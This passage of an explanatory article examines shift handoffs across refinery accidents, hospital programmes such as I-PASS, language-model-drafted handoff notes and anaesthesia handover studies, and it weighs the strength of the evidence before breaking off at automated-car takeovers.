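|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
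| 11:16 | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 13:04 | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The day board operator thought the falling reading was normal for a tower that was heating up. He became concerned that no heavy raffinate was leaving, and from 12:42 he gradually opened the bottom valve. By 13:02 liquid was flowing out as fast as it was coming in. But the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The contents expanded, and at 13:14 they spilled over the top.

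### What a fuller log would have changed

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that miscommunication about where to send the products and a poor account of the unit's condition at the shift change delayed sending liquid to storage. A useful log entry would have given the 99% reading, listed the equipment that was already full, and named the next step in the procedure. With that entry and one agreed instruction about the tanks, the day shift would probably have opened the valve much earlier.

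Even a careful lead operator could not have passed on everything that mattered, because he did not know all of it himself. He thought the tower was filled to about nine feet and did not know that the second alarm had failed. Operators had reported before the start-up that the gauge was unreliable, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair it and planned to do so afterwards. A glass panel for checking the level by eye had been unreadable for several years.

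A note of the 99% reading might not have worried anyone. The day board operator saw 97% on his screen that morning and thought it normal. In 15 of the 19 start-ups since April 2000, counting this one, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range. People receiving a note judge it by what they are used to, and these operators were used to a tower that was too full. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had already concluded in *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (2005) that nobody should have started up the tower.

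Even with a better log, some trailers would still have been as close as 121 feet to the vent, and the vent would still not have been connected to a flare to burn off the vapour. The experienced day supervisor would still have left at 10:47, during the start-up, because of a family emergency. His departure was a second handoff, but nobody took over from him. The remaining supervisor was busy with another unit.

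The operators had also worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row, and the Chemical Safety Board found that they were likely fatigued. BP had no policy for preventing fatigue. Fatigue complicates the usual remedies for poor handoffs, because longer overlaps and fuller notes add work at the end of a 12-hour shift.

### Turnover rules on paper and in practice

Continental Express's maintenance manual required mechanics to brief supervisors, outgoing supervisors to brief incoming ones, and staff to complete turnover forms and note unfinished work on the cards. The NTSB judged these procedures adequate but found that mechanics, inspectors and supervisors had not followed them.

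BP's Texas City refinery had no such requirement for its operators. A training document advised staff to emphasise communication between shifts during start-ups and suggested that supervisors' shifts overlap, but managers did not enforce this advice.

Outsiders struggle to detect when staff have stopped following a rule. Shortly after the crash, a team from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, inspected Continental Express's maintenance. The head of the agency wrote to the airline that the team had found "very few safety deficiencies". It had found nothing wrong with shift turnovers. The NTSB pointed out that once mechanics finish and sign off a job, an inspector reading the paperwork cannot tell that a note was missing at the shift change, so somebody has to watch the shift change itself. The FAA agreed to add this to its inspections and in April 1992 issued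 guidance to its inspectors on communication between maintenance shifts.

### Individuals or management

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the failure of maintenance and inspection staff to follow procedures. It listed management's failure to ensure that they did, and weak oversight by the FAA, as contributing factors. Board member John Lauber dissented because he wanted the board to name management's failure to create a culture of following procedures as a cause, ahead of the staff's mistakes.

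Lauber argued that so many lapses by so many people could not be a coincidence. Investigators had found that other employees also departed from procedure in two earlier jobs on the same aircraft. In one of them, a mechanic balanced a control surface on homemade blocks because the proper equipment had been mislaid. Lauber also noted that the airline had not filled the lead mechanic and lead inspector posts listed in its manual. The resulting confusion over supervision, he wrote, "more than any other single factor, was directly causal".

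Parts of Lauber's argument are open to challenge. The two earlier jobs had nothing to do with the crash, and the FAA's inspector for the airline did not consider the missing lead mechanic a breach of the manual, since supervisors did that work. The evening inspector had also received two warnings the previous month, one for missing a crack and one for leaving paperwork unfinished. But the events in the hangar support Lauber on supervision. The night shift asked twice about the left side, and both times the question went to a supervisor who was not in charge of the aircraft, a problem that disciplining the inspector would not have fixed.

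By contrast, the Chemical Safety Board approved its Texas City report by five votes to none, according to U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*. The disagreement was mainly with BP, whose final report treated the failure of staff to follow procedures as a critical factor that had "greatly increased" the consequences, as EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reported. But BP's other critical factors included the siting of the trailers and the design of the vent stack, and the company also identified root causes in its systems, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006).

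The U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepted that operators had made mistakes but considered BP's explanation incomplete. Only one of the 19 start-ups had kept both the level within the gauge's range and the pressure within its alarm limits. Managers had the computer data for all of them, but they investigated none of the earlier ones as abnormal and certified the outdated procedure as current every year. These operators regarded departing from the procedure as the normal way to start the unit.

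Supervisors had learned to treat the paperwork in much the same way. The day before the explosion, technicians had tested only some of the alarms when a supervisor told them to stop because there was no time. He then initialled the start-up procedure to record the checks as complete.

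## Hospital shift changes and the I-PASS programme

A hospital ward changes shift every day, while a refinery may restart a unit a few times a year. Because ward handoffs are so frequent, researchers can count the errors on a ward, change the way staff hand off, and count again, which accident investigators can't do.

### What doctors and nurses pass on

A ward handoff normally covers each patient's diagnosis and condition, current drugs, pending test results and the jobs due before morning. It should also cover any limits on care, which are easily lost, such as code status, which tells staff whether to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops. A trainee doctor quoted in *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution* recalled a handoff that left out code status, which caused confusion when the patient became unstable overnight. In *Patient handoff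 from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units*, a nursing technician described a patient who was not supposed to receive heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, but the technician on the next shift never heard about it. Some staff in the same study saw little need to pass on everything because the team already knew the patients well.

Doctors often take over patients they have been told little or nothing about. *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) describes how six daytime teams at Vancouver General Hospital leave 100 to 110 patients with one senior trainee, who covers them from 18:00 to 07:00. Under the usual practice there, the teams briefed that doctor on about 5% of patients each night, and the doctor had to rely on charts and nurses for the rest.

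Much of what nurses say at a handoff is already in the record. In one set of taped nursing handoffs, about 85% of the information discussed was available elsewhere. An incoming nurse who skips the conversation cannot look up the other 15%.

By one New Zealand estimate, medical patients see six doctors during an admission and surgical patients see ten. The number of handoffs per patient in teaching hospitals has almost certainly risen since regulators limited trainees' hours, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Shorter shifts reduce fatigue but create more handoffs. Most research on whether changing clinicians is harmful in itself has been in surgery.

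Estimates of how many errors handoffs cause vary widely. Starmer (2014), the Boston paediatrician who led the work on I-PASS, wrote that miscommunications contribute to two in three of the most serious events reported to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. She was describing communication failures in general, with handoffs as one example. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* attributes two-thirds of these events and 80% of serious errors to ineffective handoffs alone. Tam and colleagues cite earlier work that implicated poor handoffs in 20% to 24% of errors. The larger claim seems to have grown as authors repeated it.

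### How much gets through

Pothier and colleagues (2005) simulated nursing handoffs by having nurses pass on the details of 12 invented patients five times in a row. When the nurses relied on memory, all the information was lost after three handoffs. When they took their own notes, 31% remained after all five, equivalent to losing about a fifth at each handoff. When they also had a typed sheet, almost everything was retained.

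The sheet worked because every nurse in the chain could read the original text instead of the previous nurse's version of it. Real patients' conditions change overnight, however, so somebody has to keep the sheet up to date, or nurses will keep passing on outdated information.

In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (2010), Chang, Arora and colleagues studied real handoffs between first-year doctors at a children's hospital in Chicago. According to Time, the outgoing doctor talked with the incoming one for 10 to 15 minutes at the end of a night shift. Researchers then asked each doctor separately for the most important information about every patient, and asked the outgoing doctor to predict what the other would say.

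In Today's Hospitalist's *Problems with handoffs*, co-author Vineet Arora said that the most important item had failed to get through 60% of the time. The outgoing and incoming doctors nevertheless rated their communication very highly. In some of these cases, the incoming doctor may have heard the item but thought something else mattered more. That is still a failure when she is covering a whole ward, because her view of what matters decides whom she sees first.

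Another co-author was Boaz Keysar, whose earlier experiment had compared speakers with overhearers. Medindia's *Miscommunication Common During Patient Hand offs in Hospital* quotes him as saying that one would expect high stakes to reduce miscommunication but that "the opposite is true". The study had no low-stakes group, so it supports only the claim that high stakes did not eliminate miscommunication. It also found that to-do items and if-then advice were communicated better than facts passed on in bulk.

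Lack of time cannot fully explain these losses. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* reports a simulation in Geneva in which 30 hospital doctors left out almost half of the essential information. The researchers judged more than 60% of what the doctors said unnecessary. Almost no receiver summarised the handoff back to the sender.

### The five parts of I-PASS

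I-PASS is a mnemonic for the parts of a good handoff. In the invented example below, a day doctor hands off Leila, a six-year-old with asthma, to a night doctor.

| Part | What it covers | Leila's handoff |
|---|---|---|
| **I**llness severity | How worried the receiver should be | "She needs watching. She's all right now but could get worse." |
| **P**atient summary | Why the patient is in hospital, what has happened since, and the current plan | "She came in last night with a bad asthma attack after a cold. She's on a little oxygen and has her inhaler every three hours. She has a fever, so we've ordered a chest X-ray." |
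| **A**ction list | Jobs for the receiver, with times | "Check the X-ray at eight and examine her again at midnight." |
| **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do if it does | "If she needs the inhaler more than every two hours, call the senior doctor. If it's pneumonia, don't give her amoxicillin. It made her throat swell last year." |
| **S**ynthesis by the receiver | The receiver restates the handoff and asks questions | "So I check the X-ray at eight and see her at midnight. No penicillins of any kind, and I call if she needs the inhaler more often. Do her parents know about the X-ray?" |

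Situation awareness means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is about to happen. In Leila's case, it includes knowing that a child who needs her inhaler more and more often may be about to get much worse.

This scheme has a place for most of what a handoff should pass on. The summary covers the state of the work, the action list what the receiver has to do, and the contingency plans many of the rules. Reasons have no heading, so the sender has to remember to include them. Here the day doctor mentioned the swollen throat, so the night doctor knows to avoid all penicillins, not just amoxicillin.

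The last part of I-PASS is readback, which often misses omissions, so other parts have to deal with those. When Starmer's team checked handoffs, they accepted an action list only if it contained tasks or explicitly said there was nothing to do, and they applied the same rule to contingency plans. On a ward that follows this convention, a blank space stands out as a possible omission.

Standardisation may also discourage questions and reduce attention to unusual information, as HealthManagement (2013) warned in a report on nurses' handoffs in two units of a large teaching hospital. The receiver's synthesis partly addresses this because it invites questions, but a sender who has filled in every standard heading may still feel that she has finished.

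### The 2014 study in nine hospitals

Starmer and her colleagues tested I-PASS in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. Each hospital collected data for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and collected data for another six at the same time of year as the first period. The study ran from January 2011 to May 2013, with hospitals starting in three waves.

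Besides the mnemonic, the trainees had a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and a computer module. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback, and a campaign with a logo and posters promoted the change. Seven hospitals built the I-PASS headings into their electronic records, and the other two used word-processing templates.

To count errors, a research nurse at each hospital reviewed the medical records and orders five days a week, along with incident reports and reports from nurses and trainees. Two physicians then classified each suspected error without knowing whether it had happened before or after the change.

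The study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before, and the difference was not significant. Trainees also spent about as much time with patients and at the computer as before.

The handoffs also improved. Researchers checked 432 written handoff documents and 207 recordings for items such as contingency plans, allergies and readback, and every item became more common.

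### How much of the improvement came from better handoffs

The study had no control group, so other changes in these hospitals over the year could have contributed to the fall in errors. Starmer acknowledged that the design could not establish cause and effect. Tam and colleagues made the same criticism more sharply, noting that hospitals may have introduced other safety measures at the same time.

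The research nurses knew which period they were working in, so they may have searched less carefully after the programme began. Starmer's best reply is that the rate of harm the physicians judged unpreventable hardly changed, at 3.0 events per 100 admissions before and 2.8 after. Less careful searching would probably have lowered this rate too. But near misses are easier to overlook than injuries, so this does not completely rule out a change in how hard the nurses looked. The two physicians also agreed on how to classify an incident only 70% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

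The results varied greatly between hospitals:

| Hospital | Errors per 100 admissions, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 29.8 | −45% |
| 2 | 25.9 | 15.7 | −39% |
| 3 | 56.3 | 39.8 | −29% |
| 4 | 16.2 | 9.5 | −41% |
| 5 | 22.1 | 26.0 | +18% |
| 6 | 14.4 | 10.3 | −28% |
| 7 | 19.0 | 20.2 | +6% |
| 8 | 20.8 | 16.6 | −20% |
| 9 | 10.8 | 7.9 | −27% |

The changes at hospitals 5, 7 and 8 were not statistically significant. Hospitals 1 and 3 had by far the highest initial error rates and accounted for nearly two-thirds of the fall in the number of errors. Without them, the overall rate fell 13%, from 17.3 to 15.1 errors per 100 admissions. Hospitals with many errors have the most room to improve, but unusually high rates also tend to fall without any intervention.

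Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, including those where errors did not fall. Starmer suggested several explanations, including differences in how hospitals detected errors and applied the programme, and too few patients at some sites. Another possibility is that better handoffs prevent fewer errors than the overall result implies.

The breakdown by type of error raises another doubt. Drug errors made up about half of the total before the programme and did not fall significantly, though a handoff might be expected to prevent some of them. Diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, which makes sense if receivers had a better idea of what to look for. But more than half of the overall reduction came from "other and multifactorial" errors and from errors in taking a patient's history or doing a physical examination. The history and examination errors fell from 43 to none.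 A handoff programme is unlikely to have eliminated them, so part of that change may come from how staff recorded or classified them.

Even if the programme caused the whole improvement, we can't tell from the study how much the mnemonic contributed. Trainees may have taken more care because senior doctors were watching them, and might have done so with any sensible checklist. A hospital that hands out I-PASS cards without the training and observation is not using the full programme that Starmer tested.

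The programme later expanded to 32 hospitals, where adverse events fell by 47%. The fall was larger than in 2014, but the evidence is weaker because it relies on trainees' own reports. Trainees who have just learned a method meant to prevent errors may remember or report fewer of them. Training could also make them more alert to errors, which would hide part of a real improvement, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. The study also compared results before and after the programme was introduced, so it has the same weakness as the first study.

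### Randomised trials

In a trial in early 2013, Tam and colleagues randomly assigned nine ward teams to handoff training and nine to their usual practice. The 45-minute training session covered which patients to hand off, a checklist called SIGNOUT, and a fixed time and quiet place for the conversation.

The trained teams handed off more patients, at 62.9 per 1,000 patient-nights against 46.9 for the others. Their patients did not do measurably better. Reviewers found errors in the care of 4.8% of the patients handed off by trained teams and 4.1% of those handed off by the others. Transfers to intensive care and deaths were also similar.

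The trial was too small to show that handoff training doesn't work. It recorded only 20 errors, and its results are consistent with anything from training halving the error rate to nearly tripling it. A 23% fall, like the one in Starmer's study, is well within that range. The reviewers also looked for errors only among patients who had been discussed at a handoff. Since the training changed which patients the teams discussed, the two groups of patients may not have been alike.

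The training was also much lighter than Starmer's. Trainees practised once for 10 to 15 minutes, and nobody kept observing them over the following months. The control teams could have picked up the new habits, because both groups handed off to the same overnight doctors.

Tam and colleagues describe a later trial among surgical trainees as the strongest to date. It too found no difference in deaths, errors or length of stay. Randomised trials therefore don't support the large effects reported in the before-and-after studies, though the Vancouver trial can't rule them out.

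### Other hospitals and other checklists

Most later studies have had more success improving handoffs than showing that patients benefit. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 handoffs among orthopaedic surgeons. Eight of nine quality measures were still better 18 months after the training, but readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. Most readmissions have causes that no handoff could prevent, so an effect on them would have been hard to detect.

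A checklist can help people remember what they hear. *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department* (2025) reports how many key facts emergency staff remembered shortly after ambulance or helicopter crews handed children over to them. Doctors remembered 7.6 on average before the checklist was introduced and 8.9 by the end of the trial, while nurses improved from 7.3 to 8.3. Staff tended to remember more when the crew told them more.

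SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) is another widely used checklist. *Effectiveness of Nursing Documentation Frameworks (SBAR, SOAP, and PIE)*, a 2025 review, describes a study by Randmaa and colleagues in which reports of incidents caused by communication errors fell after staff received training and pocket cards. The study's comparison group was not randomly assigned and started with better scores on some measures.

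Hospitals also struggle to keep staff using a checklist once the initial enthusiasm fades. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* identifies this as the most obvious limitation of I-PASS. It cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. With the headings built into the software, staff don't have to remember them. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (2025) says it is less clear whether experienced doctors will keep using I-PASS, because most of the evidence comes from trainees.

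Every part of the I-PASS handoff improved at a Sudanese teaching hospital, according to *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (2026). But doctors there also faced supply shortages and separate information systems, which I-PASS cannot fix.

### Handoff notes drafted by language models

Software can now draft the handoff note. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for patients moving from a New York emergency department to a ward. Fixed rules copied test results, vital signs and drugs into the note, and a language model wrote the rest, including the patient's history, the possible diagnoses and the plan. The model was a small version of Meta's Llama 2, which the researchers trained further on notes from 1,500 emergency visits. They chose a small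 model because patient data had to stay on the hospital's own computers. The results are weak evidence of how larger, more recent models would perform.

Three emergency physicians compared the system's notes with notes physicians had written for the same 50 patients. They scored each note from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The safety scores assumed that nobody would correct the draft. The physicians' notes scored higher on every quality, including usefulness (4.36 against 4.04) and safety (4.50 against 4.06). The raters had helped prepare the system's training data, which might have made them lenient towards it, but they still preferred the physicians' notes.

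Missing information and faulty reasoning were more serious problems than invented facts, usually called hallucinations. The raters found five invented facts and judged that they posed little or no risk. Of the 150 ratings (three for each note), 13 put the risk from missing information at level 2, one step short of life-threatening, and 11 did so for faulty reasoning. None of the physicians' notes received a level 2 rating for either problem. The raters did not consider any error in either set of notes life-threatening.

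Automatic scoring gave the opposite result, so a hospital that relied on it alone would have chosen the worse notes. One standard measure, which counts pairs of words shared with a reference note, gave the system 0.322 and the physicians 0.088. Such measures give higher scores to notes that are detailed and stay close to the source text, while physicians write briefly and use jargon.

Hartman and colleagues also observed that physicians' handoffs often include information that appears nowhere in the patient's notes. If a nurse mentions at the bedside that a patient seems confused and nobody records it, the physician can still pass it on, but a system that works only from the record can't.

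Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested two larger models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, on 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. They counted inaccurate statements and hallucinations separately. Like Hartman and colleagues, they used past visits, so no ward doctor used these summaries to treat a patient.

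Hartman and colleagues plan to have the emergency physician review and edit each draft before it goes to the ward. This means the person who treated the patient checks the draft, but the check depends on her reading fluent text critically at the end of a busy shift.

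## Changing anaesthetists during surgery: do handoffs themselves cause harm?

The effects of a handoff are easier to isolate in surgery than on a ward. A ward doctor coming on duty takes over many patients at once, and an error made overnight may have nothing to do with the handoff. In surgery, there is one patient and one record, and one anaesthetist replaces another at a known time.

The anaesthetist keeps the patient unconscious and manages breathing, blood pressure and fluids. She has to brief her replacement while still doing this. The monitors show the patient's current state, but not how hard it was to insert the breathing tube or what the surgeon is worried about.

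These briefings do lose information. PPAHS's *Could Intraoperative Handoff Checklists Prevent Medical Errors?* (2015) describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which a checklist improved what anaesthetists passed on about drugs and fluid balance. More of the incoming anaesthetists could also recall patient details afterwards. These results don't show whether the missing details had been harming patients.

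### The Ontario study

In 2018, researchers in Ontario published the largest of the 14 studies reviewed in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026). Their study covered 313,066 adults who had major surgery between April 2009 and March 2015. Ontario anaesthetists use a special billing code when they permanently take over an operation, which let the researchers identify 5,941 patients (1.9%) whose first anaesthetist handed off and did not return.

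Within 30 days, 44% of patients whose surgery included a handoff had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of those without a handoff. Adjusting for differences between the two groups reduced the gap to 6.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 4.5 to 9.1. If handoffs caused all of the adjusted difference, they harmed one extra patient for every 15 handed off. The adjusted death rate was 3.9% with a handoff and 2.7% without.

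The researchers advised hospitals to avoid unnecessary handoffs until someone showed how to make them safe. A later study of 102,156 heart operations in the province, *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, also found more deaths among patients with a handoff at 30 days and one year.

### Why long operations have more handoffs

Suppose a surgeon expects to finish by mid-afternoon but finds a tumour stuck to a large blood vessel. The patient bleeds heavily, and the operation is still going when the anaesthetist's shift ends. The bleeding makes both a change of anaesthetist and a complication likely, even if the change itself does no harm.

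This is confounding, in which a third factor makes two things occur together although neither causes the other. In the Ontario data, operations with a handoff lasted 321 minutes on average, compared with 199 for those without. Operations with a handoff were also more often urgent (42% against 27%) and more often on the brain or nearby structures (17% against 6%).

The researchers corrected for this by weighting. They estimated each patient's chance p of having a handoff, based on factors such as age, illnesses, type of surgery and length of surgery. They counted each patient who had a handoff 1/p times and each patient who did not 1/(1 − p) times. For example, if 50 similar patients each had a 2% chance of a handoff and one of them had one, that patient would count 50 times and the other 49 would count about 1.02 times each, so each group would represent all 50 patients.

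Weighting made the two groups similar in everything the researchers had measured. For example, the weighted average length of surgery was 207 minutes in one group and 200 in the other. But weighting cannot correct for factors missing from the data. Hospital administrative records don't show, for instance, whether a tumour was stuck to a blood vessel. The researchers also didn't know when the handoff took place, or how experienced the surgeon and the replacement anaesthetist were.

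The types of complication give some reason to doubt that handoffs caused them. After weighting, patients with a handoff were nearly twice as likely to have a surgical wound reopen (6.4% against 3.5%) and about twice as likely to bleed (4.7% against 2.2%). An anaesthetist who doesn't hear that an antibiotic is due could contribute to a wound problem, but both complications depend heavily on the surgeon and the difficulty of the operation. The researchers treated these comparisons as exploratory because they had checked so many complications.

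Adjustment can also hide real harm. If a newly arrived anaesthetist slows an operation down, comparing only operations of similar length removes part of the handoff's effect.

Adjustment made an even larger difference at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. In *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care*, the rate of death or major complications among 138,932 patients rose with each additional handoff, from 8.8% with none to 21.2% with four or more, nearly a threefold increase in the odds. After adjustment, each handoff was associated with 8% higher odds, or about 36% higher for four handoffs.

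### Cohorts that disagree

Researchers elsewhere have made the same comparison, and their adjusted results do not agree. Most of the figures below come from the review by Zou and colleagues. The outcomes differ between studies, so the rows show the spread of results but can't be compared exactly.

| Operations | Patients | Bad outcomes with a handoff, after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
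| Major surgery, Ontario | 313,066 | 16% to 32% higher |
| Non-cardiac surgery, Cleveland | 138,932 | 5% to 10% higher for each handoff |
| Non-cardiac surgery, US, 2016–2021 | 121,077 | 5% to 12% higher |
| Chest surgery, China | 6,962 | 3% to 50% higher |
| Inpatient surgery, US, 2005–2014 | 140,754 | 10% lower to 2% higher |
| Inpatient surgery, US, 2014–2017 | 12,111 | 8% lower to 19% higher |
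| Children's surgery, US | 78,321 | 25% lower to 13% higher |

Kannampallil, Lew and Pfeifer (2021) studied children's surgery and found no association between handoffs and harm. In a Chinese study, Zhang, Zhou and Li (2025) looked only at serious heart problems after chest operations.

*Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* suggests that the conflicting results may come from differences in how hospitals staff operating theatres or in how researchers deal with confounding. Staffing matters because a Canadian anaesthetist usually looks after one patient directly, while in many American hospitals a senior anaesthetist supervises trainees or nurse anaesthetists. If only one of the two changes, someone who knows the patient remains. But two of the four studies with the clearest association come from American hospitals, so staffing can't fully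 explain the conflict.

### The HandiCAP trial

Randomly assigning patients to have a handoff or not deals with confounding, because a patient with a difficult tumour is equally likely to end up in either group.

Melanie Meersch-Dini, an anaesthetist at University Hospital Münster, and her colleagues ran such a trial at 12 German centres between June 2019 and June 2021, reported in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022). They randomly assigned 1,817 patients, 908 to a complete handoff from one anaesthetist to another and 909 to the same anaesthetist throughout. All had serious existing illnesses and were due to have major surgery lasting at least two hours. In the handoff group, the median anaesthetic lasted about four and a half hours, and the handoff came 144 minutes after the start.

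The trial's investigators hypothesised that handoffs increase harm, according to its public register entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of Handover of Anesthesia Care on Adverse Postoperative Outcomes*. They chose the same main outcome as the Ontario researchers (death, readmission or a major complication within 30 days) and nearly the same list of complications.

The study found no increase in the outcome with handoffs. It occurred in 30% of patients with a handoff and 33% of those without, a difference of 2.5 points. The confidence interval ran from 6.8 points lower with a handoff to 1.9 points higher. Among patients with a handoff, 2.1% died, compared with 3.4% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Serious complications affected 22% of patients in both groups.

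### How much harm the trial could have missed

The German trial is hard to reconcile with the Ontario result. Its main outcome is compatible with at most 1.9 extra patients harmed per hundred, while the lowest Ontario estimate was 4.5. The intervals for deaths don't overlap either, since the German one ends at 0.2 percentage points more and the Ontario one starts at 0.5. The intervals for complications alone barely overlap. The most likely explanation is that much of the Ontario gap came from the difficulty of the operations, though the two countries also organise anaesthesia differently.

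The German trial does not rule out the smaller effect found in Cleveland. For patients like those in the trial, 8% higher odds would mean about 1.7 more bad outcomes per hundred, which falls inside the trial's interval. By a standard calculation, researchers would need roughly 24,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a harm that small. It would still be worth knowing about because, by the Ontario researchers' estimate, more than 9 million patients a year would have a handoff during surgery if hospitals worldwide made handoffs at Ontario's 2015 rate.

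Zou and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias on one point, because the supervisors who arranged the handoffs knew which group each patient was in. A supervisor could, for example, have sent an especially capable replacement to a patient in the study.

In their 2026 review, Zou and colleagues pooled this trial with observational studies and reached the opposite conclusion. Across eight studies, they estimated that handoffs raise the risk of death or serious complications by 44%. Their search, which ran to June 2025, found no other randomised trial.

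Their 44% is probably too high. They describe it as an average of adjusted results, but nearly all the adjusted results for this outcome in their table are lower. They may have pooled raw rates instead. An earlier review that added up raw events in four of these cohorts got a similar estimate of 40%.

The studies' results also varied widely, and by the usual measure 97.6% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Zou and colleagues considered the average robust because removing any one study barely changed it, but that would also happen if most of the cohorts shared the same bias. One randomised trial of 1,817 patients is better evidence on whether handoffs cause harm than this average, even though the average covers about a million patients.

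### What a newcomer notices

The German result also makes sense if handoffs do some good. The new anaesthetist looks at everything afresh and may notice a problem the first one has stopped seeing.

The first evidence came from interviews about near misses. In a 1978 study, researchers conducted 47 interviews with anaesthetists at an American teaching hospital and collected reports of 359 preventable incidents, such as a loose breathing tube or a syringe mix-up. Human error played a part in 82% of them. By 1982 they had 1,089 reports, of which 96 involved an anaesthetist who was relieving a colleague. In 28 of the 96, the newcomer discovered the error or its cause. None of the reports described a patient harmed because of the newcomer.

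We can't tell from these numbers whether relief does more good than harm overall. The anaesthetists reported from memory, and a mistake that a newcomer catches is easier to remember than an omission that nobody notices. Early results from a second hospital were less favourable, with changes of anaesthetist causing as many incidents as they uncovered. The researchers concluded that relief may be good practice, but only if the anaesthetists transfer information and authority carefully.

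In the American study of 140,754 operations listed above, patients whose anaesthetist took a short break had about 7% lower odds of death or major complications. A break involves two handoffs, one when the colleague arrives and one when the first anaesthetist returns. If every handoff were harmful in itself, a break should do more harm than a single permanent handoff, unless the rest and the colleague's fresh check of the patient make up for it. But anaesthetists are more likely to take a break when an operation is going smoothly, so confounding may make breaks look safer than they are, just as it makes permanent handoffs look more harmful.

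### Fewer handoffs or less tired doctors

Hospitals can't eliminate handoffs without making someone work longer. Two American trials of trainee doctors tested this trade-off. FIRST randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes in 2014–15, and iCOMPARE did the same with 63 internal medicine programmes in 2015–16. Some programmes kept the standard limits, which included a 16-hour cap on shifts for first-year trainees. The others could schedule longer shifts with less rest between them, as long as trainees averaged no more than 80 hours a week.

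Longer shifts reduced handoffs. In the FIRST trial, 7% of trainees under the flexible rules reported having to leave during an operation, compared with 13% under the standard rules. For handing off patients with active problems, the figures were 32% and 46%.

Patients did about equally well under the flexible and standard rules. In FIRST, 9.1% of surgical patients died or had serious complications under the flexible rules, compared with 9.0% under the standard rules. In iCOMPARE, 12.5% of patients in the flexible programmes died within 30 days, compared with 12.2% in the standard programmes. The change from the previous year stayed within the one-percentage-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

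These trials cut handoffs by lengthening shifts, which brought no measurable benefit to patients. They don't isolate the effect of handoffs, because longer shifts can also tire doctors. Fewer handoffs may have helped patients about as much as fatigue harmed them, or neither may have mattered much. Senior doctors also supervised the trainees and could catch some mistakes caused by handoffs or fatigue.

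### Less orderly handoffs

The handoffs in HandiCAP took place under favourable conditions. According to a Rethinking Clinical Trials summary of a talk by Meersch-Dini, the trial excluded operations at night and at weekends. None of the hospitals had a standard handoff protocol, but her team told the anaesthetists what information to pass on and let them decide how, which was more guidance than many doctors get. German hospitals also have a senior anaesthetist who supervises three or four operating theatres at a time, so a replacement with a question had someone else to ask.

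The replacement could also check much of the briefing against the patient. An anaesthetist who isn't told about heavy bleeding will still see the blood pressure fall. The operators on Piper Alpha had no such warning, because nothing at the pump showed that a valve was missing one deck up. The trial measured only medical outcomes, so anaesthetists may have lost as much information as other people do and recovered it from the monitors in time.

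The result therefore applies best to a daytime handoff between two qualified people who talk face to face beside the patient. In that setting, changing anaesthetists does not seem to cause anything like the harm inferred from the Ontario figures. The result provides little evidence about an emergency at three in the morning, when the person leaving may be exhausted and the one arriving may have just come from another operation. Meersch-Dini listed off-hours surgery among the questions her trial left open, since fatigue and stress may matter more then.

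## Drivers taking back control from automated cars

An automated car uses a chime and a dashboard symbol to tell the driver to take over, and the driver has a few seconds to do so. This gives the driver much less information than the bedside briefing that incoming anaesthetists got in the German trial.

In conditional automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself under certain conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather. The driver may look away from the road but must resume driving when the car signals that it is reaching its limits. SAE International, the engineering body that defines levels of driving automation, calls this Level 3. At Level 2, which is already common, the car also steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop, so it doesn't depend on a driver. Driverless taxis work this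 way, sometimes with help from remote staff.

A takeover request is the car's signal that the driver must take back control. The time budget is how long the driver has to do so after the request. Takeover time is how long the driver actually takes, usually measured up to the first deliberate steering or braking. The request gives little or no information about the surrounding traffic.

### From the chime to steady driving

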